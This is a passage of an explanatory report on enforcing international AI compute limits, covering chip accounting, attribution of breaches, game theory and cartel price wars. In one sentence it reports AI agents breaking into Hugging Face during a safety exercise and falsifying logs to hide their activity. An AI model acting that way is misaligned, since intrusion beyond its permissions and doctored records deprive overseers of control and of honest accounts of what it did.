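# Collective and targeted punishment when a breach of AI limits cannot be traced to a state

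## What does it mean to detect a breach of an AI limit without knowing who committed it?

An AI limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power ("compute") that states and their companies may use for artificial intelligence, or on the size of the training runs they use to build new models. Advocates of such limits want to slow a race that no competitor would leave on its own. No such agreement is in force. Anyone drafting one has to decide how the parties will respond if one of them breaches the limit. The decision is hardest when they know that a breach has happened but not who committed it. They can then punish everybody, punish one party on suspicion, or do nothing.

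Suppose ten states cap the compute any of them may use in a single training run. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the states keep a shared register of them. Once a year, inspectors compare the number of chips manufacturers have sold into those states with the number in declared data centres. One year, the second number is several thousand lower. The sales records end with a reseller that has closed down, and all ten governments deny having the missing chips.

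Detecting a breach of an AI limit involves three separate questions: whether a breach occurred, where it occurred, and which state must answer for it. Even the first can be uncertain. Chip records may not match the chips inspectors find because some chips burned out or a clerk made a mistake. Unregistered chips could be used for an oversized training run, but their owners may have used them for something the limit allows.

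Knowing where a breach happened also does not always show which state is responsible, because a company can rent computers in another country and run them from home. The US Commerce Department already addresses this in its export controls, which it tightened on 16 November 2026 to limit China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If an oversized run took place in such a centre, the violator would be the host state under a treaty that makes each state answer for its territory, but the tenant's government under one that makes each state answer for its companies. Governments might also learn who is responsible before they learn where the run is. A defector, for example, could convince nine governments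 that the tenth is behind a secret run without knowing which building houses it.

Records can also mislead. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An investigator relying on such logs might discover an intrusion without learning who was behind it.

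### Why rivals might keep a limit at all

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard account of how rivals can keep an agreement that nobody can enforce. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Here, each of two states either restrains itself or races. The payoffs below are invented. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

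| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so if they play only once, both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. With ten states, each still does better by racing whatever the others do, and all ten do worse when all race than when all hold back.

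The result can change if the game is repeated, so that the players meet again in every period. Each player gives the next period a weight δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. This weight, called the discount factor, measures patience, and it also falls if a government doubts that the agreement will last. Suppose each state restrains itself as long as the other has done so, and races forever after a breach. With restraint, a state gets 3 in every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). With a breach, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as a breach whenever δ is 1/2 or higher. At δ = 0.9 the totals are 30 for restraint and 14 for a breach. At δ = 0.3 they are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the agreement fails. The threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

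The threat of punishment is weaker when a breach can be kept secret. Let d, the detection probability, be the chance that a breach by one state raises an alarm in a given period. An alarm is a public signal, possibly false, that some party has exceeded the limit. If there are no false alarms and an undetected breach goes unanswered, then by the same arithmetic δ must be at least 1/(1 + d). This minimum is 1/2, as before, when detection is certain, but it rises to 0.67 when d is 0.5 and to more than 0.9 when d is 0.1. Delay has a similar effect. If the others take three years to respond, a state with a yearly weight of 0.9 gives their response a weight of only 0.73.

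The model assumes that there is always a comparable next round, which may not be true for AI. If a secret training run gave its owner a lasting lead, later punishment might have little force. In its analysis of the US-China talks, War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on strategy, quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will put a high value on a successful breach and a low value on what follows. A government that fears its own racing could cause a disaster would value racing less, so a limit would need a weaker threat behind it.

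### Signals, errors and punishments

In the textbook game each player sees the other's move, but the parties to an AI limit would mostly see signals. A public signal is an observation that all parties share and that depends, with some error, on what they did. The missing chips are a public signal, and since all ten states see the same count, they can all change their behavior together. If one government begins to race because of secret intelligence that only it has seen, the other nine cannot tell whether it is punishing a breach or committing a new one.

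An anonymous alarm carries no information about which party caused it. If the parties thought before the alarm that state A was three times as likely to cheat as any other, they will still think so afterwards, but they will be surer that somebody cheated. Attribution is evidence that shifts suspicion towards one party rather than another, and it can be anything from weak to conclusive.

The parties can make three kinds of error:

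- They miss a breach. The violator bought its chips from a maker whose sales never entered the register, and the count comes out right.
- They respond to a false alarm. A warehouse fire destroyed the chips and nobody recorded the loss. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that a compliant state sets off an alarm in a given period.
- They misidentify the violator. State A bought the chips through a shell company in state C, and the others blame C.

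Even when each state's false-alarm rate is low, the chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of states. If f is 1 per cent a year and false alarms are independent across states, at least one of ten compliant states will trigger a false alarm in nearly 10 per cent of years, or about once a decade.

Each error weakens deterrence, which depends on the gap between a state's risk of punishment if it breaches the limit and its risk if it complies. Missed breaches lower the risk for violators, false alarms raise it for compliant states, and misidentification does both, because the violator escapes and a compliant state is punished. A government that expects a 60 per cent chance of punishment if it cheats and a 50 per cent chance if it does not has little reason to comply, even if other states consider their penalties harsh.

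How the errors play out depends on the form of the punishment. Collective punishment is a response that lowers every party's payoff. In the chip case the ten states might suspend the cap for three years, and all of them, the violator included, would return to racing. Targeted punishment falls on one party and spares the others: nine states keep to the cap and stop selling chips to the tenth. (The law of war uses "collective punishment" for a different thing, penalties on people for offences that they did not commit.)

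An alarm is enough to trigger collective punishment, even if no one knows which state committed the breach. Collective punishment also deters breaches, since the violator loses along with everyone else. But it harms compliant states each time, even when the alarm is false. Targeted punishment spares them if the other states identify the violator correctly. In practice, the two would overlap somewhat. An export ban on one state also costs the exporters sales, and a single government can start a collective punishment if it leaves the agreement out of distrust and the rest follow.

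### Where AI diplomacy stands in late 2026

The agreements discussed here are all proposals. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed only to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry considers a first session complete and places the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead.

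Neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks declines to call them arms control. It treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, and lists the difficulty of detecting cheating among the obstacles to anything stronger. Governments can easily drop such measures. In 2023 Russia said it would stop sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that an earlier US-China dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva in May 2024, did not outlast the change of administration in Washington.

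The incident channel could relay reports of a breach, but it would not detect one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like when they set up their hotline in 1963, whereas no shared definition of an AI incident exists. Even with a definition, the channel would work only if governments were willing to use it. A government that has lost control of a system may well report it, but one that is secretly training above a cap would not.

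The November meetings added little that anyone could check. Beforehand, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding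 also covers only the use of AI in war and does not limit compute.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone for a president who had resisted regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the same week he repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report on the preparations, says the dialogue was not due to meet again until 27 November, after the summit. None of these announcements contains a binding limit on compute or training.

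Other governments have asked for more. In September, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They want mandatory testing with outside review and want governments to report serious incidents to one another. They ask the UN only to consider a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Inspectors cannot count capabilities as they would count chips. According to the Tribune, the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign.

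A breach is harder to attribute when more states are party to the limit. If the only parties were the United States and China, a government that knew it had complied, and that trusted the detection, could infer that the other had not, though it might struggle to convince anyone else. In a treaty among twenty states, the same government would still have nineteen suspects.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to reach an international AI safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, adds that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need approval from both the United States and China.

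## Which signs of a breach name the violator?

The number of suspects left after an alarm depends on the evidence that raised it. An inspector who finds an oversized training run in a registered data centre knows who operates the building. But if a yearly count comes up several thousand chips short, as in the example of the ten states, it shows only that the chips are missing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared computing from checks on undeclared computing. For computing that a state declares, a verifier has to confirm that each model came from the data and code its developer claims to have used. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to confirm that known data centres have no unexplained working hours and that nobody keeps a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips. Because declarations include names,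 a breach at a declared facility can usually be tied to at least one named party, whereas a breach at a hidden facility comes with no such name.

Hidden facilities are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody monitors. They argue that as a breach requires less compute, the search for unmonitored chips is the first of these tasks to fail. The breaches that are hardest to detect are therefore also the most likely to be untraceable to a violator. The paper does not address how states should respond.

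The table compares nine kinds of evidence. The fourth column names a state only where the evidence itself points to one, without relying on any treaty rule about whose actions a state is responsible for.

| Evidence | Does it reveal a breach? | Does it reveal a place? | Does it point to a responsible state? | What causes false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Indirectly: chips are missing, but their use is unknown | No | Sometimes, through the last recorded buyer | Delivery delays, unsold stock, scrapped chips, clerical errors |
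| Chip location registry | Indirectly: a chip has moved or gone silent | Yes, the last reported site | The host of that site and the registered holder's home state | Faulty chips, repairs, moves that nobody reported |
| Satellite images | No, only a likely data centre | Yes | The host | Other buildings with heavy cooling equipment |
| Power use | No, only a large steady load | Yes | The host | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, hospitals |
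| On-site inspection | Yes, if inspectors learn what the chips are doing | Yes | The host and the operator's home state | Counting mistakes, refusals meant to protect secrets |
| Workload checks | Yes | Yes, because the site is already known | The operator's home state, and the customer's if the logs name one | Permitted work that resembles training, imperfect re-runs |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Often | Often, and they may reveal who gave the order | Mistaken or malicious reports |
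| National intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Misread information that other states cannot check |
| A model more capable than the limit should allow | It suggests one | No | The developer's home state | Better algorithms, which get more from the same compute |

### Checks inside declared data centres

The simplest check is an inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A location registry could also use signals that the chips exchange with servers around the world, because the delay in each reply shows roughly where a chip is. Either check would raise an alarm about particular chips, and the registry lists who should have them.

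Counting chips does not show how they are used. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, called "compute accounting". A data centre logs its chips' work, and a verifier re-runs parts of the log on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then tries to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. An alarm is a block of chip-hours that the operator cannot explain. The cause may be innocent, such as a crashed job or a re-run that gives a slightly different result, but the verifier knows which operator the hours belong to.

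Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research before anyone could use them. Baker and colleagues expect that security features in chips, and devices attached to chips, would not stop a determined violator until research makes substantial progress. Inspections and interviews need less preparation, but a government has to let the inspectors in.

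### Satellites and power meters

Satellite images can show a data centre that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, the power a site needs to run the equivalent of roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sites of that size can be recognised by their cooling equipment, which is unusual for buildings of their floor area, while smaller sites use the same cooling units as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

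The figure rests on a single open analysis, which used an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better. How much the threshold matters also depends on the limit, because a smaller site could breach a lower cap. Four of the eight proposals set a strict cap on a training run, and the caps range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

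Power records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the US energy statistics agency has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw large, steady loads. If an image classifier wrongly flagged one in a hundred of 10,000 such buildings, inspectors would have 100 false leads and perhaps one real one. A visit would resolve most of them. Until then, the other parties would know each site's address and host state but have no proof of a breach.

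### Insiders, spies and surprising models

A whistleblower may know things that instruments cannot detect, such as what the run was for, who paid for it and whether a minister approved it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the few methods states could use almost at once, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but their findings are harder for third parties to verify. A government with a good source might therefore be certain who breached the limit and still fail to persuade other governments.

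When a model is too capable for the limit, the developer's name is usually on the product, but it may be unclear what the developer did. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter article on US export controls, cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories carry traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those laboratories could get such chips only by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Smuggling was never lawful, but renting generally was when the year began. Even if DePue is right, the traces don't show which of the laboratories, if any, broke a rule.

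Under a compute limit there would be more doubt, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. An impressive model might come from a training run that exceeded the limit or from a better method that the limit allows. The developer could settle the question by opening its training logs, but that would again mean relying on workload checks.

### Chip accounting in practice

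Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has made the fullest public attempt to account for the world's AI chips. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers estimate sales mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, then divide the chips among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. They put the chips they cannot assign in a category called "Other".

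Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Epoch AI's own pages support these proportions. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. Epoch AI puts the share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent, or about 14.3 million. Adding some 550,000 for Elon Musk's xAI and some 850,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave gives the same 15.7 million, so the chips with a named owner appear to belong to seven American companies.

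The accounting is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. It counts H100-equivalents instead of physical chips, and one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3. Chips can also count as "traced" without anybody having followed a shipment. Epoch AI, for instance, assigns Nvidia chips to Microsoft by estimating Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue. That is a reasonable way to study the market, but an inspector could not use it to tell whether a given chip had disappeared.

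An alarm based on totals of this kind would go off constantly. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation. The 4 million difference is 400 times the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, and all of it may be chips in transit or waiting for electricity. Bookkeeping errors can also be large. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the researchers discovered in April that they had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

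Real diversion is smaller than either of these. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI assumes that these chips did not come from the largest buyers, so most of them must be in the "Other" category. At the median estimate they would make up about a fifth of that category, mixed in with the chips of law-abiding cloud firms and companies such as Tesla. The range is wide largely because the proportion of smuggling that comes to light is unknown. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent for it, with a range from 10 to 80.

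The same report shows that a count reveals much more when it covers a single owner's chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators therefore know which company to ask about the gap of about 50,000. Some allege that the chips went to China, but this is unproven, and there may still be an innocent explanation.

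A treaty registry could be designed to show who was the last registered holder of a missing chip. Manufacturers would enter each chip by serial number, and every later holder would have to record selling, moving or destroying it. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could track new chips this way because so few firms make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the specialised memory those chips need. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres.

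Chips that left the factory before the registry opened are harder to account for, because their owners would have to declare them and nobody could be sure that the declarations were complete. These chips would become a smaller share of the total if production kept growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, unregistered older chips would fall to at most 40 per cent of it after one year and 16 per cent after two. A limit on compute might well slow that growth, and old chips would then matter for longer.

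### Why a location is not a culprit

The same newsletter reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China. The 10 per cent can be consistent with the 5 per cent figure for Chinese companies, which counts chips by owner, excludes smuggled chips and stops at the end of 2025. Neither figure shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts computers rented by a laboratory as the cloud company's, and its "China" category covers companies based there, whether or not they have ties to the government. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

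The Megaspeed case touches four countries: a Singaporean company, data centres in Malaysia, American chips and a suspected destination in China.

The treaty determines whether the host state or the customer's government answers for a run on rented computers, and the two rules need different evidence. If the host answers, satellite images and power records are enough to name a state, and its government can send in the police. But a small country with a large data centre industry would then answer for foreign customers whose work it may be unable to understand. If the customer's government answers, the blame falls closer to whoever gains from the run, but the other parties need to know who the customer is, and satellite images can't show that.

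Washington's November export rule depends on who a data centre's customers are. It requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to ChinaTalk, the rule applies according to a customer's ultimate parent company and also covers intermediaries who knowingly serve such firms. ChinaTalk estimates that rented computers abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States.

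A company may also act without its government's involvement, and employees without their company's. US prosecutors have charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. If a treaty had banned those shipments and made each state answer for everything its companies' staff did, the United States would have been the violator, even though its own prosecutors brought the case. But a treaty that excused governments for whatever their companies did in secret would give governments a reason not to look for violations.

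### Reporting duties and complicity

Reporting duties could help other states tell a complicit government from an unaware one. Each government would have to report the large stocks of chips on its territory and the large rentals its companies make abroad. It would also have to explain any discrepancy by a deadline and admit inspectors if the explanation failed. A missing report always identifies the government that owed it, even though the breach itself may be anonymous. Enforcement could begin with a demand for an explanation, well before any penalty.

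Baker and colleagues point out that a state with something to hide may refuse to cooperate with inspections. The other parties could presume that the refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make refusal itself a violation. The new US rule already treats companies somewhat like this, since a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers counts as potentially in violation.

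How strongly a refusal points to guilt depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose that exactly one of the ten states is behind a breach, that each is equally suspect, and that a guilty government would refuse inspection 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 10 per cent of the time, perhaps to protect military secrets. If state A refuses before anyone has asked the others, the probability that it is guilty rises from 10 to 47 per cent. If the other nine then agree to inspections, it rises to 80 per cent, before any inspection has taken place. But if innocent governments refuse 40 per cent of the time, the same ten answers put the probability at 40 per cent.

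These numbers are invented, but they show why less intrusive inspections could help. If inspections protect a state's models, data and code, innocent governments have less reason to refuse them, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a breach. Asking every state also helps, because each acceptance shifts some suspicion onto any state that refuses. Random audits could provide some of this evidence before any alarm.

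A government that reports on time but lies is harder to identify, because its report looks like everyone else's until something contradicts it. The best check is a second record of the same event. If both the seller's and the buyer's governments had to report each transfer of chips, a false report by one would contradict a true report by the other.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports to China. The mismatch reveals a route, but it does not show whether Malaysian officials looked away, exporters mislabelled the goods or the two customs services counted differently. It also appears only because China recorded the imports. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so its customs service had little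 reason to leave them out. Under a treaty that made the same imports a breach, a complicit importer would have a strong reason to omit them, and the two records might then agree.

Comparing states' reports does not help when two states conspire or when one trains on chips it made itself. The others would then have to rely on insiders, intelligence or a model that revealed the training run. If the records of two among ten suspects contradict each other, the suspects narrow to those two. That is often enough to decide where to send inspectors. It also partly meets the condition game theorists call pairwise identifiability, which requires that breaches by two different parties change the evidence in different ways.

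If a company broke the limits without its government's knowledge, the government's report would be false but honest. The report would look the same as a lie, but the government might act differently once the alarm was raised. It could open the site, hand over the customer's records and prosecute the company, all of which would be harder for a government that had ordered the run. A treaty could therefore hold a state responsible for failing to investigate, and leave the company's original breach to the state's own courts. Some complicit governments would stage an investigation and scapegoat a manager, but they would at least have to stop the run.

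## Why does an untraced breach lead to punishing everyone, and what does that cost?

Some investigations will fail to identify which state caused the alarm, even after inspectors have visited the sites and every government has answered its questions. Suppose this happens among five states that share a limit. If they let the matter drop, a state that can hide a breach has no reason to comply next time. If they draw lots and punish one state, a violator bears only a fifth of the extra risk of punishment that its breach creates, so the penalty has to be five times as heavy to deter it as it would be if all five were punished. There may be no penalty that heavy. Even if there is one, each state is chosen equally often, so each loses as much on average as it would if the group imposed the lighter penalty on all five every time.

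That leaves collective punishment. Economists worked out how threats of this kind operate, and what they cost, by studying cartels.

### Cartels that can see only a price

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to sell less than they would in competition, to raise the price. Each member can gain by secretly selling more than its share. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that this temptation was the greatest obstacle to collusion. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel might hold together even though no member can see what the others sell.

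In their model, all firms sell the same good at one market price, which depends on their total output and on demand. Demand moves at random and no firm observes it directly, so a low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand fell. The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. Once the price falls below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does during that time, and then return to their shares.

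A firm that overproduces earns more immediately, but it makes a low price more likely and suffers in the resulting price war like every other firm. The agreement holds if the extra profit from selling a little more is no greater than the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

These price wars break out even though no firm cheats. The firms know each other's costs, so each can work out that the others have no reason to overproduce and that a low price comes from weak demand. In Green and Porter's model the wars keep the cartel together, whereas economists had often read repeated price wars as a sign that a cartel kept collapsing and re-forming. By the same reasoning, an AI limit that the parties suspended from time to time might be working as they intended, though an outsider would find it hard to tell.

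In the model, firms cannot single out a suspected cheat for punishment, because they can change only their output, and extra output lowers the price for everyone. States can punish one country by refusing to sell it chips while still selling them to the rest. They would fall back on collective punishment because they lacked evidence of who committed the breach.

Green and Porter assumed a particular form of punishment, with one trigger price and a price war of fixed length. In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti looked for the best scheme available to such a cartel. They found that after each period the firms either start afresh or begin the worst outcome they can sustain, with no penalty in between. Pearce later explained why, in a passage available in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010). A milder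 punishment has to follow a wider range of prices to deter as much, and a wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), the three extended the result to a broader class of games and showed that, under certain conditions, every efficient arrangement must switch between extremes in this way.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

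Railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast openly ran a cartel from 1880 to 1886, before federal antitrust law existed. Their Joint Executive Committee set official rates and gave each railroad a share of the traffic. Green and Porter thought the industry fit their assumptions well.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data to test whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the railroads' prices, and rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the cartel's members also switched between cooperating and competing. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, repeated his analysis. His method classes 246 of the 328 weeks as cooperative and the other quarter as price wars. The cartel held throughout 1880 and 1883 but for only half of 1881 and 1885. In the repeated estimates,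 other things equal, grain rates were about 40 to 100 per cent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars, depending on the method and on which weeks counted as cooperative. The number of cooperative weeks is uncertain, since press reports of the time put it at only 203.

Green and Porter's appendix describes a hypothetical cartel in which the price falls below the trigger in one normal week out of forty and each price war lasts ten weeks. That makes about one war a year, and they note that Porter's estimates for the railroads are about the same.

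Porter's test shows that the price wars happened, but not what set them off. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison (1994) built four signals of cheating from the railroads' quotas and actual traffic, such as one member's unusually large share. He found little evidence that any of them triggered a war, but unexpected changes in demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar result with different data, tracing the wars to errors in traders' forecasts of the New York grain price. Both results match the theory's prediction that members go to war over bad luck.

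Other explanations fit much of the same record. *The JEC Revisited* blames the railroads' price wars on their debts. It compares the railroads with the express-delivery cartel of the same years, whose members were all creditors and which never broke down. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed studies of many cartels and concluded that price wars often come from disputes over how to share the gains when conditions change. An unexpected change in demand could start such a dispute as easily as it could trip a trigger, so Ellison's finding does not show which one happened. The railroads are good evidence that a group can return to cooperation many times after collective breakdowns, but weaker evidence that the members planned the breakdowns as a deterrent.

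Levenstein and Suslow also describe a theory by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner in which price wars can occur without uncertainty. During a boom, each member has more to gain by undercutting the others, so the cartel lowers its price to keep them loyal. Ellison tested this theory against Green and Porter's and found some support for Green and Porter's. Even so, the parties to an AI limit might similarly have to loosen it without any alarm if a scientific advance made one oversized training run much more valuable.

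### What the threat costs each state

The same logic gives a formula for the loss from collective punishment under an AI limit. On a scale where each state's payoff is 1 in a period when all show restraint and 0 in a general race, a state that breaches while the others comply gains an extra g in that period. In the table near the beginning, the payoffs are 5 for the violator, 3 for restraint and 1 for racing, so g is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1.

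The parties see only an anonymous alarm, which comes with probability p if everyone complies and probability q if one state breaches. After an alarm, a public random draw ends the agreement with probability φ. Otherwise the parties carry on as before. This follows the all-or-nothing pattern that Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found to be best.

Let v be a state's average payoff per period when all comply, with later periods discounted. It would be 1 if the agreement lasted for ever. The present period has weight 1 − δ in this average and the future has weight δ. The future is worth v if the agreement survives and 0 if it ends, so:

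v = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − φp)v

A breach brings an immediate gain of (1 − δ)g. It also raises the chance that the agreement ends this period from φp to φq, which costs the violator δφ(q − p)v. The threat therefore deters a breach if:

(1 − δ)g ≤ δφ(q − p)v

The parties should choose the smallest φ that satisfies this condition, since a larger one would end the agreement more often and deter no additional breach. At that φ the two sides are equal, which means that δφv = (1 − δ)g/(q − p). Putting this into the first equation and dividing by 1 − δ gives:

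v = 1 − gp/(q − p) = 1 − g/(L − 1)

Here L is the likelihood ratio q/p, which measures how many times more probable an alarm is after one breach than under full compliance.

A breach raises the chance of an alarm from p to q, so to cancel a gain of g from breaching, an alarm must impose an average loss of g/(q − p) on each state. States that comply also face alarms, with probability p in each period, and suffer the same loss.

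In an example with five states, each has a false-alarm rate f of 0.02 per period, a breach by one of them raises an alarm with probability d = 0.5, and g is 1. If all five comply, the chance p of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 0.096. If one state breaches, the chance q of an alarm is 1 − 0.5 × 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or 0.539, because no alarm sounds only if the breach goes unnoticed and the other four cause no false alarm. An alarm is then 5.6 times as likely after a breach as under compliance, and each state loses 1/4.6, or 0.217, of the value of restraint.

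With δ at 0.9, the smallest φ that deters a breach is 0.32. An alarm occurs about once every ten periods and has about a one in three chance of ending the agreement, so the agreement lasts 32 periods on average. If a period is a year, that is longer than many treaties last. Each state does far better than in a permanent race, where its payoff is 0.

The loss depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

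| False-alarm rate per state (f) | Chance of an alarm if all comply (p) | Share of the value of restraint lost | Lowest workable δ | Average life of the agreement at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | No end |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.104 | 0.70 | 77 periods |
| 0.02 | 0.096 | 0.217 | 0.74 | 32 periods |
| 0.05 | 0.226 | 0.617 | 0.88 | 6 periods |
| 0.08 | 0.341 | No agreement possible | None | None |

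The formula gives a positive value only if L is greater than 1 + g, which is 2 when g is 1. The last row doesn't meet this condition, because an alarm there is less than twice as likely after a breach as under compliance. Today's public estimates of who owns the world's chips wouldn't meet it either, because their bookkeeping errors are too large.

The temptation to breach, g, matters as much as the evidence. In the example, each state would lose 65 per cent of the value of restraint if g were 3, and no agreement could survive if g were above 4.6. Because g is measured against the benefit of avoiding a race, it will be high for a government that expects to win the race or thinks a race would do little harm.

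The loss also grows as more states join, since each adds its own false alarms. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that in large groups, a threat to punish everyone fails unless the players are extremely patient.

### Two ways to lower the cost

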